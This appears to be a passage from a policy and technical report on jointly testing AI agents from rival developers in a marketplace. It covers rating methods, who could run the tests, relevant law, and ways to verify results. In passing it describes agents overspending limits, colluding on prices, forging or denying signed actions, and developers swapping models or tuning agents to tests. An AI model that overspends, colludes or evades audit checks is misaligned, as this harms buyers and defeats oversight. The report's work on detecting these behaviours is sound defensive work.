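A tiny difference in the results can greatly change the scores. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost equal. If C wins 50.1% of its games against A, the three form a cycle and all score 0. If A wins 50.1%, A comes first, C is just behind and B drops to −1.5, which corresponds to an 18% chance of winning against A. Twenty games between A and C could not show which case is true. An evaluator should repeat the calculation with resampled runs and report how often the ranking changes.

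Nash averaging also requires one side to gain exactly what the other loses. This holds in Go, but in a negotiation, the buyer and supplier can both gain from a deal or both lose if they fail to agree. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a copy-proof rating for any number of participants whose interests may partly coincide. In the marketplace, the participants would be the buyer and the supplier, each choosing which developer's agent to use.

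The method imagines a coordinator that picks a combination of agents at random, with fixed probabilities. The rating of agent a′ is how much a participant would gain on average by always using a′ instead of the coordinator's pick:

rating(a′) = Σ σ(a) × [G(a′, others) − G(a)].

Here σ(a) is the probability of combination a, G(a) is what the participant earns from it, and G(a′, others) is what it would earn by switching to a′ while the others kept their picks. The method chooses the probabilities that make the largest of these gains as small as possible, holds fixed the gains it cannot reduce further, and repeats the process for the remaining agents. No rating is above zero, and the best agents have ratings closest to zero. A copy of an agent offers the same gain as the original, so adding it does not affect the ratings. In two-player games where one player gains what the other loses, the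 method ranks agents the same way as Nash averaging.

Marris and colleagues tried this on a variant of rock-paper-scissors that penalises both players for making the same choice. By changing the mix of opponents, they could make an ordinary average favour rock, paper or scissors, but the three choices' deviation ratings stayed equal. They also rated language models on benchmark results from August 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first because each was better than the others at some tasks.

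Both methods protect only against exact copies. In a real test, two identical agents will get slightly different results because their runs vary, and two customised versions of one agent may also behave slightly differently. The evaluator should still check which entries share a model and harness.

Ignoring copies can also be a disadvantage. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticises Nash averaging because it may base scores on only a few tasks and doesn't let evaluators give some tasks more weight. If 70% of suppliers use the same agent, a buyer needs to know how well its own agent bargains with that one, so an average weighted by market share is more useful than a rating that ignores copies.

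### Ability profiles

A rating does not show what an agent is good at. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to infer this from the entries in the Melting Pot contest. The organisers had labelled each of the 51 test scenarios with whichever of 16 cooperative demands it made, such as following a convention or returning a favour. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicate demands and those not associated with lower scores, which left seven.

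To predict an entry's score in a scenario, their model multiplies one number for each demand. That number is the entry's estimated ability to meet the demand if the scenario includes it, and otherwise a *base chance*, which represents how well the entry does without that demand. In a simplified version with three demands, suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.9, an ability of 0.8 to follow conventions and an ability of 0.5 to return favours. In a scenario that includes those two demands but not the third, the predicted score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Because the model multiplies, a strong ability cannot fully make up for a weak one.

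The profiles give reason to doubt that the contest's ranking measures cooperation. Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, so they did well when the scenario did not demand cooperation. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leaders may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. Some lower-scoring entries were better at following conventions and returning favours.

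It is less clear how well the profiles predict new situations. Tešić and colleagues left several entries out of the profile analysis because the model predicted them poorly. They also had 16 results from each scenario and split the results individually between training and test data, so at least some of the test scenarios also appeared in the training data. A test on entirely new scenarios would be more convincing.

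The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes an earlier set of profiles, based on different abilities, that predicted scores with an average squared error of 0.025, compared with 0.042 for using each entry's average score. A machine-learning model that gave no profile did better than both, with an error of 0.012. An evaluator who only wants to predict scores may therefore not need a profile.

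Profiles are most useful for finding out what to improve, but the test has to separate the abilities. In the contest, the same scenarios required agents to choose partners, cope with time pressure and deal with exclusion from the group, so no analysis could tell these three abilities apart. In the marketplace, an evaluator who lowers the spending limit in runs with a tight deadline should therefore also lower it in some runs without one.

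| Method | Best use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by market share | Estimating how an agent will do in the current market | Goes out of date when the shares change |
| Nash averaging | Comparing agents in two-sided contests where one gains what the other loses | Small changes in the results can move an agent a long way |
| Deviation ratings | Comparing agents when their interests partly coincide | Need a payoff for every combination of agents and roles |
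| Ability profiles | Finding an agent's weaknesses | Depend on how well people have labelled the scenarios |

The marketplace operator should not use any of these methods to decide which agents to admit. If the evaluator measures success by profit, a supplier's agent that fixes prices could rank first on the average and on both copy-proof ratings. The operator should first apply its limits on collusion, overspending and other harms, and then publish a table of results for every pair of agents that passed, with the number of runs for each pair. A buyer could use the table to choose an agent based on its results with the suppliers the buyer deals with.

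## Who could write the standard and run the tests

A joint evaluation scheme involves four jobs: writing the standard, running the tests, accrediting evaluators (confirming they are competent) and acting on the results. The operator of the server marketplace could try to do all four, but an organisation that does several of these jobs can use one to protect its interests in another.

| Job | A decision it involves | Who should not control it alone |
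|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Whether an order counts as overspending if the limit fell a minute earlier | Developers, who could define their agents' usual failures as acceptable |
| Running the tests | Whether to repeat a run after a software fault | The marketplace operator, which earns commission from the suppliers under test |
| Accrediting evaluators | Whether a laboratory's results count | Developers, who may prefer lenient laboratories |
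| Acting on results | Whether to admit, restrict or exclude an agent | The evaluator, which could lose customers if its results lead to exclusions |

Developers and evaluators should both help write the standard, because developers know how their harnesses fail and evaluators know which rules are too vague to apply. Neither group should have a majority among the people writing it.

### Six kinds of candidate

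| Candidate | Access to agents | Independence | Skill | Funding | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Good where developers agree | Independent of developers, but not of government policy | Strong in security testing | Public budget | Usually none |
| International network of institutes | Through its members | No single government controls it | Varies between members | Members' budgets | None |
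| Independent non-profit | Whatever developers grant | High if developers do not fund it | Strong, but with few staff | Grants and donations | None, though it can publish |
| Industry consortium | Potentially the best | Low | Strong | Members' fees | Only over members, by contract |
| Platform operator | Every agent that trades there, but not its internals | Mixed, since it profits from sales | Knows the market, may lack testers | Commissions | Strong, within its own platform |
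| Academic contest | Agents that teams submit | High | Strong in method | Grants and sponsors | None |

The main US government candidate is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known until 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's web page of the same name describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The page does not list joint tests of several developers' agents.

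The centre does have the access such tests need. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators test models before and after release. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often supplied models with reduced safeguards. But permission to test a company's model may not include permission to put it in a negotiation with a rival's agent, so the agreements might need a new clause.

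NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) comes closer to the subject. It has three parts: voluntary guidelines to support industry standards, open protocols, and research. Interactions between agents appear in the research part, which covers how agents prove their identity to people and to each other. NIST also wants agents to work smoothly with one another's systems. A marketplace could use this work to find out whose agent made an offer, but not whether the agents are fixing prices.

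The incident guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA that the previous sections drew on has a similar limit. Its definition of an agent includes systems with several sub-agents, but the sub-agents in its example run under common orchestration software, which agents from rival companies don't have.

Task Group 8 of NIST's AI consortium, which deals with agent capabilities, monitoring and containment, could extend this work. MeriTalk describes the group as a forum where organisations that build and evaluate highly capable agents can discuss incidents. ExecutiveGov reports that the group's members commented on the incident guidance before publication. The group could draft definitions and reporting rules for joint tests, although NIST's plans for this area have no deadlines.

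The international network of government institutes, formed in 2024, already runs what it calls joint testing exercises. In a 2025 exercise, institutes from several countries tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The institutes worked together, but the agents they tested did not interact with each other. The network's experience would still help in writing a standard, because it shows where testers get different results from what should be the same test.

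METR is an independent evaluator, a US non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access to models. A developer can still refuse that access, and a joint test needs consent from every developer involved. If six developers each independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all six would agree would be only about 26%.

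Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, in 2023, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. If the Forum ran the tests, the same companies would have to approve results that embarrassed them. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown some willingness to do this. In 2025 each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the findings. Each test examined one company's model at a time, but the exchange showed that rivals can arrange access without handing over the trained network.

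A platform operator can enforce a standard most directly. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent used customers' Amazon accounts without identifying itself as an agent. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the customer's permissions. Amazon also offers its own AI shopping assistant, so a test it designed could favour its own product even if every rule looked reasonable. An operator with an agent in the test should let someone else choose the evaluator and make the final decision on admission.

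Contests such as Concordia are useful for trying out new methods. Teams trying to win expose weaknesses in the scoring, and nobody loses access to a market if an experiment fails. But a contest ends when its organisers run out of money or interest, and a company with a weak agent can choose not to enter.

### What current law requires

Current AI law mostly places duties on one developer or one auditor at a time.

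| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most computation-intensive models | A safety framework and a yearly audit of the developer's compliance | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | A state agency, and auditors that seek a state designation | Criteria for recognising expert auditors | January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors that check compliance with state law | Registration and independence | January 2029 |
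| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluation and risk reduction for each provider's own models | August 2025 |

None of these laws expressly requires a joint evaluation, but some could support one.

Illinois's AI safety law applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, but does not have to test the model itself.

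The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines catastrophic risk by what a developer's model could "materially contribute to", which could cover harm in which other companies' agents also took part. But a single incident must cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. If each overspending agent in the server marketplace exceeded its limit by $10,000, it would take 100,000 orders to reach that sum. The Act also lists the kinds of conduct that count, such as theft or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and the list doesn't include price-fixing.

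The Act could lead to joint tests indirectly. If a developer promised them in its published framework, the auditor would have to check whether it kept the promise. The penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But a developer that expected bad results could avoid this by not promising joint tests. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that it creates no private right to sue, so a buyer harmed by an agent could not sue under it.

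California's SB 813 requires the state to develop criteria for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer or deployer has to hire one. The law may still help produce a standard, because the state must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those groups could propose a method for testing different developers' agents together. The law does not limit them to tests of one model, although its independence rules refer to a single "party being assessed".

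An earlier version of the bill gave developers a stronger reason to take part. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This change removes an incentive to be tested, but it is safer for buyers. Under the earlier version, a certificate based on testing each agent alone could have protected a developer whose agent failed only when working with other agents.

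From 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register before they audit compliance with California law. It also sets rules for their independence (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors may not assess systems they helped to build for the client, and the people doing an audit may not negotiate for a job with the client during it. Anyone who had a relevant job with the client in the past 12 months may not work on the audit.

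These rules would cover a joint evaluation only if it checked compliance with state law, but a standard could borrow them. It would have to apply them to every participant, which would leave fewer people available as staff. If six developers had each employed a different 10% of the qualified people in relevant jobs during the past year, the 12-month rule would exclude 60% of those qualified. The standard might have to let some of the excluded people advise on methods without access to their former employer's records.

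*The European Union.* Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 gives providers a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety chapter lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems as possible sources of systemic risk, so a provider that signed it has a reason to consider how its model behaves with others. The provider can do this with simulated partners or copies of its own model, and does not have to involve another developer.

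Article 92 also gives the Commission a power that most evaluators lack. It can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It may do this to check compliance when other information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. If it obtained access to two providers' models, it could try to test them together, but the article describes evaluating one model, and a provider could challenge a wider reading. The power also covers models, not finished agents with their harnesses and tools.

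*Embedded evaluators.* Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies currently depends on the companies' consent. Reuters reported a proposed limit of one company at a time. Under that limit, evaluators would see one participant in depth but could not run the joint test, which requires a view of all of them. They could check that their host had submitted the same agent it sells to customers.

### Obstacles, and what can be done about them

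Competition law is a serious obstacle because a joint test gathers information about rivals in one place. If suppliers could see how each other's agents set their lowest prices, they could use the test to coordinate prices. The evaluator should therefore keep the full records and give each developer only its own agent's private data and a summary of the rest.

Even a summary can reveal a supplier's lowest price. If the evaluator reports that two suppliers' average lowest price was $9,600, a supplier that knows its own was $9,800 can work out that the other's was $9,400. The evaluator should publish prices only as averages over enough suppliers to prevent this, or not at all. Overspending rates are less sensitive, so the evaluator can still publish them for each pair of agents.

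Writing the standard raises a different competition problem, because established developers could write rules that newcomers cannot meet, such as requiring an agent to have completed 1,000 earlier negotiations. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are most favourable to standards when participation is open, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard and everyone can obtain it on fair terms. To stay close to these conditions, the working group could publish a voluntary standard, and the marketplace operator could decide separately whether to require it. A large operator would still need legal advice, since a dominant company's entry rules can also break competition law. In the United States, companies can ask the Justice Department how it would view a planned collaboration.

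Trade secrets are easier to protect, since an agent can take part without revealing them. Under SB 813, an auditor that redacts its own report must describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. When evaluators need confidential records, a joint evaluation could sensibly apply the same rule to its published results. Edwards reports that CAISI has also worked with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

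Terms of service can prevent testing even when an agent is sold publicly. A supplier might forbid customers to run automated tests, publish comparisons or use its agent's output to improve a competing product. Some database companies have long barred customers from publishing benchmark results without permission. The marketplace's entry agreement should override these terms for registered test runs and bar developers from suspending the evaluator's accounts. A ban on training rival models with the recorded output can remain, because the tests do not require such training. Outside the marketplace, an evaluator would have to negotiate with each company.

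The plan with 1,040 runs would cost $10,400 at $10 a run. Staff, secure computers, legal agreements and investigations would cost far more. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the state's estimate for an earlier plan to register California's AI auditors as $5 million to $10 million a year. That estimate covers a whole state programme, so it is not a forecast for one marketplace, but it shows that the institution can cost much more than the computation.

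A marketplace with yearly sales of $1 billion could raise $1 million for testing with a 0.1% levy. Small marketplaces could share an evaluator and a set of standard scenarios. In a related approach, the Illinois Act lets the state divide its administrative costs among the large developers, as Levi and colleagues note.

National rivalry is harder to solve with money. CAISI's remit includes looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems and helping to secure US dominance of international standards. A Chinese developer would have little reason to give it an unreleased agent, and an American developer might be just as reluctant to use a Chinese laboratory. Open-weight models are a partial exception, and CAISI has assessed one from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2. For closed models, laboratories in different countries could use the same scenarios and reference agents and exchange only the results.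 Their findings would be easier to compare, but no laboratory would observe closed agents from both countries interacting.

When a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if its current fee is fixed. California lets designated auditors accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, provided the fee does not depend on the result. Illinois requires auditors to be free of financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but the developer still hires them.

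*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that compared pollution auditors chosen and paid by the factories with auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central pool and subject to repeat measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment alone would achieve. A marketplace can adopt all of these measures by collecting fees in a common fund, choosing the evaluator at random and having a second evaluator repeat some of the runs.

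### Accreditation

Drawing evaluators by lot works only if everyone on the list is competent. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, is an established way to check this. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom's UKAS or NIST's laboratory programme, examines whether a laboratory's staff are qualified, its methods suit their purpose and its records make results traceable. It also checks the laboratory's impartiality, confidentiality and handling of measurement uncertainty.

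Laboratories are accredited for specific kinds of test, so one accredited to test the security of network equipment could not claim accreditation for joint tests of agents. Laboratories must also compare their results with other laboratories' results where possible. For a joint evaluation, an accreditation body could give two laboratories the same agents, scenarios and settings. If one found overspending in 12 of 400 independent negotiations (3%) and the other in 30 of 400 (7.5%), chance alone would be unlikely to produce so large a difference. The body could then look for a cause, such as different rules for orders placed just as the spending limit changes.

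Accreditation does not show that an agent that passes the test is safe, because a laboratory can follow a bad method perfectly. It also requires a settled method for assessors to check, and none yet exists for joint tests. The first evaluators will therefore have to work without accreditation for this task, and the standard should set a date by which they must obtain it. California's register would not be a substitute, because registration does not mean that the state endorses an auditor.

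### A precedent from the Bank of England

Financial regulators have faced a similar problem. A bank can test its own response to a crisis, but it cannot learn from that test whether its trading partners' responses will make the crisis worse. In 2023 and 2024 the Bank of England ran a *system-wide exploratory scenario* to examine these responses together. About 50 organisations took part, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade.

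The Bank described ten business days of severe turmoil in financial markets. In the first round, participants calculated their losses and need for cash and told the Bank how they would respond, such as by selling bonds or borrowing. The Bank checked whether these plans were compatible with each other, then held a second round that took account of what it had learned about the participants' combined behaviour. It published its final report in November 2024.

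The comparison revealed mismatches that separate tests would have missed. Some funds expected to borrow more than banks were willing to lend them in a crisis. So many participants wanted to sell sterling corporate bonds, and so few wanted to buy them, that trading could have seized up. Partly because pension funds now had larger reserves, the government bond market held up better than it had in 2022, when forced sales connected with those funds led the Bank to intervene. The Bank published findings about the system and did not treat the exercise as a pass-or-fail test of individual firms.

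The marketplace could use the same two-round design. Suppose its largest supplier goes offline, and four buyers' agents each try to order 40 servers from the same second supplier, which has 100 in stock. Each order is sensible, but together they come to 160. In the second round, the evaluator could tell the agents about the shortage and see whether they share the stock, bid up the price or send so many requests that the service collapses. The buyers would learn that their backup plans depend on the same supplier, and none of them would have to see another's instructions.

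The comparison fails in several ways. The Bank asked people what they would do, and their answers may differ from their actions in a real crisis. An evaluator can observe what agents do over repeated runs. The Bank also had a central position in the financial system and the support of other regulators. No public body has that position among AI developers. The exercise took about 17 months from its announcement to the final report. Developers could replace most of the agents in that time, so an AI version would have to finish in weeks.

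### Two arrangements that could work now

The first arrangement suits a marketplace that can set conditions of entry. A working group of developers, deployers, evaluators, buyers and independent researchers writes the standard, perhaps through NIST's consortium or a California working group. The marketplace's operator requires every agent to take the test and collects a levy on sales. An outside administrator picks an evaluator by lot, pays it from the levy and has a second evaluator repeat a sample of the runs. A panel made up mostly of buyers sets the limits before the test and hears appeals. The operator then admits, restricts or excludes agents according to those limits, and publishes its reasons if it departs from them.

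This scheme can begin without a new law, but it applies only within the marketplace. An excluded developer can take its agent to a competing marketplace with weaker rules. A popular developer may also be able to resist, because the operator could lose more by excluding its agent than the developer would lose by leaving. The levy keeps individual developers from paying their own evaluators, but the operator still controls the budget and could cut it after an unwelcome result. A contract that fixes the budget for several years would reduce that risk. Even a shared evaluator may be too expensive for a small marketplace.

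The second arrangement is a yearly exercise based on the Bank of England's and run by a government institute. Several developers would submit agents under voluntary agreements, and the institute would run them through one or two crises, such as a supplier failure or a false report that spreads between agents. It would report privately to each developer on its own agent and publish the combined findings. Because nobody would pass or fail, developers would have less reason to refuse to take part or to tune their agents to the test. The institute could also examine risks that cross several marketplaces, which no single operator can see.

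A buyer could not use such an exercise to choose a supplier, and a developer could ignore what it learned. CAISSI would need to interpret its remit more broadly to study ordinary commercial failures, though it could start with fraud or attacks on shared infrastructure, which are closer to its security work. The more careful companies might be the ones that take part, so the findings could understate the risk. The institute would also have to decide in advance what to do if it found an immediate danger. Its agreements should let it warn affected platforms at once, even if that reveals which developer's agent was involved.

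## How outsiders could check the results

Buyers in the server marketplace see only the published report, whoever ran the test. Suppose they read that agent A exceeded its spending limit in 1% of negotiations. A buyer who relies on this figure accepts four claims: the tested agent is the one on sale, the evaluator ran the agreed test, nobody altered or left out a run, and the evaluator scored the runs fairly. Any one of these can be false even if the other three are true, and no single check covers all four.

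| Claim | Main checks | What a successful check proves | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested agent is the released one | Fingerprints, hardware attestation, statistical comparison | The same files ran in both places, or both versions gave similar answers | The developer may change the agent later or give some customers another version |
| The evaluator ran the agreed test | A fingerprint of the plan, attestation of the test software | The plan did not change after the results came in | The plan may have been weak, or a developer may have seen it |
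| Nobody altered or left out a run | A public list of runs, logs that each participant signs | The records are complete and match what participants signed | All the participants may have signed a false record |
| The evaluator scored fairly | Re-scoring, planted faults | The scores follow from the records and the published rules | The rules may miss the harm |

Repeating the test with a second evaluator can expose problems with any of the four claims, but it does not show which claim is false.

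### Fixing the agent and the plan in advance

A *cryptographic fingerprint*, or hash, is a short string that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a different one. Nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint, so a developer can commit to one version of its agent by publishing the fingerprint, without showing the agent to anyone.

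1. Each developer calculates separate fingerprints for its model, harness, instructions, tools and permissions.
2. The evaluator does the same for the test plan, which includes the compositions, the numbered runs, the scoring rules and the pass marks.
3. The evaluator puts all the fingerprints in a dated public log before the first run.
4. After the last run, the evaluator publishes the plan, and anyone can recalculate its fingerprint.
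5. An auditor with access to the released agent recalculates the agent's fingerprints and compares them with those in the log.

Short secrets need extra protection. If a rival knows that a file contains only a spending limit in whole dollars, up to $20,000, it can calculate all 20,000 possible fingerprints in less than a second and find the match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file and keeping it secret until the file is opened.

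Separate fingerprints are useful because deployers customise their agents. If a buyer writes its own instructions, its agent as a whole will not match the tested one, but the buyer can still check that the model and the harness are the same. A mismatch shows only that something changed, because correcting a spelling mistake alters the fingerprint as completely as removing a safeguard.

A fingerprint also does not prove that the registered file is the one that ran. A developer could register one model and connect another, and if the model runs on the developer's own servers, nobody else can recalculate the fingerprint.

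### Hardware attestation and its cost

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ties the fingerprint to the program that actually runs. The prototype uses a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the computer's owner cannot read or change what happens inside.

The protected environment starts from published software, and the hardware signs a statement identifying the software it loaded. The developer and the auditor check that signature. The developer then sends its encrypted model to the environment, and the auditor sends the test questions and scoring program, so neither sees the other's material. The environment runs the test and signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the scoring program to the result. This statement goes into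 a public log.

Customers can later use the model in another protected environment, which stops if the model's fingerprint does not match the audited model's. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audit, so customers can check that the audited model produced it.

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The table compares that test with runs of the same compressed model on an ordinary processor and of a less compressed version on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for language models.

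| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Correct answers on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected environment | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

At the prices in the table, the protected environment costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 in the paper's introduction is the ratio for the ordinary processor. If each of 12 agents used 50,000 tokens per run, the 440 runs of the marketplace plan would cost about $15,300 instead of $317. The delay is a bigger problem than the price, because each agent would need seven and a half hours per run to produce its tokens, compared with four minutes on the GPU.

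Some GPUs now have protected environments of their own. Schnabl and colleagues expect these to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but did not measure this. They also note that the protection did not yet extend across several GPUs, which limits model size. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenMined has tried protected GPUs with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

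For models that do not fit, Schnabl and colleagues propose auditing a compressed version and certifying that it came from the full model. The certificate does not prove that the two behave the same way, so a marketplace should treat the result as evidence about only the compressed version unless a comparison shows that both overspend equally often.

Attestation also depends on trusting the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware. Running the test on several manufacturers' hardware would let each reader choose which manufacturer to trust, but an attacker who broke into any one of these systems could expose the model and the questions.

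The prototype tested one model at a time on fixed questions. In a joint test, each developer's agent would need its own protected environment, and these environments would have to exchange messages during the run. The attestation would also have to cover the harness. If only the harness ran in the protected environment and called a model on the developer's servers, the attestation would not show which model answered.

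### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer prove that a model with a given fingerprint produced a given output, without revealing the model. It relies on mathematics instead of a manufacturer's hardware, so there is no chip for an attacker to break into. But the method is slow. Schnabl and colleagues describe one system that proves evaluation results this way as "orders of magnitude slower" than their own approach.

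zkLLM, a system published in 2024, handled a model with 13 billion parameters. It took up to 15 minutes to prove one inference, meaning one pass of an input through the model, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Many open-weight models that companies now use for agents have hundreds of billions of parameters. Even at zkLLM's speed, if 12 agents each called their model 30 times and every call needed one proof, a single marketplace run would take 90 hours to prove.

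An evaluator could instead ask for proofs of a random sample of calls. If a developer had secretly used another model for 5% of its calls, a sample of 60 would include at least one of those calls about 95% of the time, and the proofs would take 15 hours. The developer must hand over all the outputs before it learns which calls the evaluator will check. It must also keep the inputs and the random numbers the model used, because without them it could not prove its outputs even if it had used the right model.

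The proof covers only the model's calculation. If the model correctly wrote "do not order" and the harness placed the order anyway, the proof would still be valid.

### Comparing the tested and public versions

For a large closed model, the evaluator may have to compare the behaviour of the audited and deployed models to check that they are the same. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors develop "statistical model signatures" for this check, but they do not specify a test.

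In a simple version, the evaluator would send short negotiation problems to both the tested agent and the public one, using ordinary customer accounts for the public one. The evaluator would send each problem many times and compare the answers. If the tested agent accepts a certain offer 50% of the time and the public agent 60%, the evaluator needs nearly 400 answers from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

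The public agent and the tested one may differ even if a comparison finds no significant difference. Suppose each overspends in 5 of 100 trials. The margin of error for the difference is about 6 percentage points, so the public agent could still overspend twice as often as the tested one. The evaluator should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable. At this failure rate, ruling out a difference of more than about 2 points takes roughly 900 trials of each version.

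Even a close match is evidence only about the kinds of problem in the sample. A developer could keep its agent's behavior on those problems the same but change how the agent responds to a rival's private message. A mismatch does not prove deception, since the developer may have updated the public harness in the meantime.

A closed model can also change during the test. Brundage and colleagues use the term *configuration drift* for changes in the system around a model, such as new instructions, a looser safety filter or different rules for routing requests between models. The version name may stay the same. To detect such changes, the evaluator can run the comparison at the beginning, middle and end of the series, using new problems of the same kind so that the developer cannot easily recognise them.

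The evaluator should also mix the order of the runs. If it finished all the runs with A and B before starting those with A and C, an unannounced update to A in between would look like an effect of A's partner. Mixing the order spreads the update's effect across both compositions. A's developer should also sign a list of every change it made during the series. The developer could lie, but that would give the operator grounds to exclude it. The section "When a result expires" covers how long a result stays valid after such a change.

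### Accounting for every run

The numbered list of runs lets outsiders spot omissions. If the plan contains 440 runs, the report has to account for all 440, including any that were stopped. An outsider who finds results for only 431 can ask about the other nine.

A list cannot show whether someone edited a run's log, so each participant should also sign the log during the run. A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Each agent's harness signs every message it sends and a receipt for each one it receives. Every log entry also contains the fingerprint of the previous entry.

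Suppose A's buying agent offers $9,400 in entry 57. If the evaluator changes this to $12,400, A's signature no longer matches. If the evaluator deletes the entry, entry 58 still contains the deleted entry's fingerprint. The evaluator could recalculate the later fingerprints, but it could not reproduce the participants' signatures on them. It should also publish the final entry's fingerprint after each run, so nobody can replace the whole log months later.

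Signed logs cannot stop the participants from all agreeing to a false record. A developer might also refuse to sign an entry after its agent has done something embarrassing. Signing each entry immediately leaves less opportunity to refuse, and the evaluator should keep disputed entries and mark them as unsigned.

### Which agent signed the log

A signature identifies a key, so each agent needs its own key. If six A agents share one, no one can prove from the log which of them overspent. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a post on NIST's cybersecurity blog, sets out ten principles for this kind of problem. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and leave a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter.

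In a joint test, the agent should not have access to the signing key. An agent that can run commands and read the key could sign an order it never placed, or deny an order it did place.

The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. The log should do the same by recording blocked orders as well as completed ones. An order that the marketplace blocked is still evidence that the agent tried to overspend, and an evaluator that recorded only completed orders would wrongly credit the agent with staying within its spending limit.

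An agent's identity does not prove that it runs the tested model, since a developer can put a new model behind the same key. NIST accepts that current technology does not fully meet every principle, according to Biometric Update. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the underlying NIST project did not aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, although later versions might. The principles are therefore easier to apply in a marketplace that registers its participants than on the open internet. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

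### Checking logs that contain secrets

Publishing the complete log would let outsiders check everything, but it would also show suppliers how their rivals bargain. The evaluator can instead fingerprint each field of an entry separately, using a different random number for each, and publish only the fingerprints. To check for overspending, a second evaluator would open the price and the spending limit but not the messages. Each developer could open its own fields.

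If even a second evaluator should not see the prices, the scoring program could run in a protected environment and release only the number of orders above the limit. This works for fixed rules but is harder for a suspected price-fixing message, because someone has to read the message to settle a dispute about it.

Harmless-looking details can also reveal secrets. If a supplier's agent always takes two extra rounds when an offer is near its lowest price, readers can infer that price from the number of rounds. The public log should therefore leave out message times and round numbers unless readers need them for a particular check.

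### Withheld scenarios and NIST's testbed

Developers can prepare their agents for any scenario they have seen, so the evaluator needs to withhold some. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a testbed for withheld material. Data providers contribute unpublished data and a task, and developers submit models to be tested on them (NIST, 2026). As a neutral third party, NIST runs the tests and publishes each model's scores with their uncertainty.

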